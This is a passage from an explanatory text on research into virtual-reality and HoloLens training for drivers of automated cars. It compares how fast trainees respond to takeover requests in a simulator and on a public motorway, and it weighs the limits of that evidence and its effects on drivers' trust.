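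By the third request, the groups no longer differed significantly. The manual readers may have learned from the first two requests, or they may have hurried because the warning was shorter. Practice also didn't clearly improve the driving that followed. The groups stayed in the lane about equally well and came about equally close to the stationary car, which not everyone avoided safely. Half the headset group reported little or no sickness, and everyone finished the lesson, although one person who also gets sick in ordinary cars had severe symptoms.

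The 2018 experiment tested the gain only in a simulator, and Sportillo and colleagues called for tests in real vehicles. Sportillo's thesis and *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training* both describe one such test. Sixty people travelled about 25 kilometres on a public motorway in a car they believed was automated, but an experimenter in the passenger seat drove it with controls hidden behind a panel. Beforehand, 20 people had watched a video in the car, 20 had trained in the car with a HoloLens, and 20 had used a virtual reality headset and a game wheel.

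For takeover requests with 10 seconds' warning, the headset group took over in 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 for the other two groups. At 90 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in that extra second. The HoloLens group had also rehearsed takeovers, but only with videos, because people couldn't steer the parked car during the lesson. Only the headset group had practised by driving, which probably explains its advantage better than the type of display does.

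The evidence that the training carries over to the road is encouraging but not strong. The analysis covered 55 urgent requests and treated them as independent, even though some drivers received several. Traffic determined when many of them occurred. On the first request of the drive, which matters most for a new owner, the headset group responded 2.4 seconds faster than the video group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The car had no sensors to record lane position or the distance to other vehicles, so it is unknown whether the drivers who responded faster also drove better.

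Age may also matter. Among people over 56, the HoloLens group took an average of 4.4 seconds across all requests and the headset group took 6.3, only slightly less than the video group's 6.7. Each of these groups had about seven people, so the result is only a reason to test older drivers separately. They might find it harder to apply what they learned in a virtual cockpit to a real one.

Training mainly improves understanding, and practice can save the driver time at the first request. Training can't provide information about the road on the day or give the driver more authority. It may also teach drivers the wrong lesson about trust. Trust in the automation rose in all three groups after the motorway drive, but a human had been driving, and the supposed automation had worked perfectly.

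Both experiments taught people to respond to a takeover request, which a Level 2 driver never gets when the system fails silently. A headset would also be well suited to teaching drivers about silent failures. A trainee could follow a virtual lorry for 20 minutes, see it swerve around a stationary car, and find that their own car does nothing. Experiencing the crash once in a headset might be more convincing than the instructions that Victor and colleagues gave their drivers, but researchers would have to test whether the lesson lasts through months of faultless driving.
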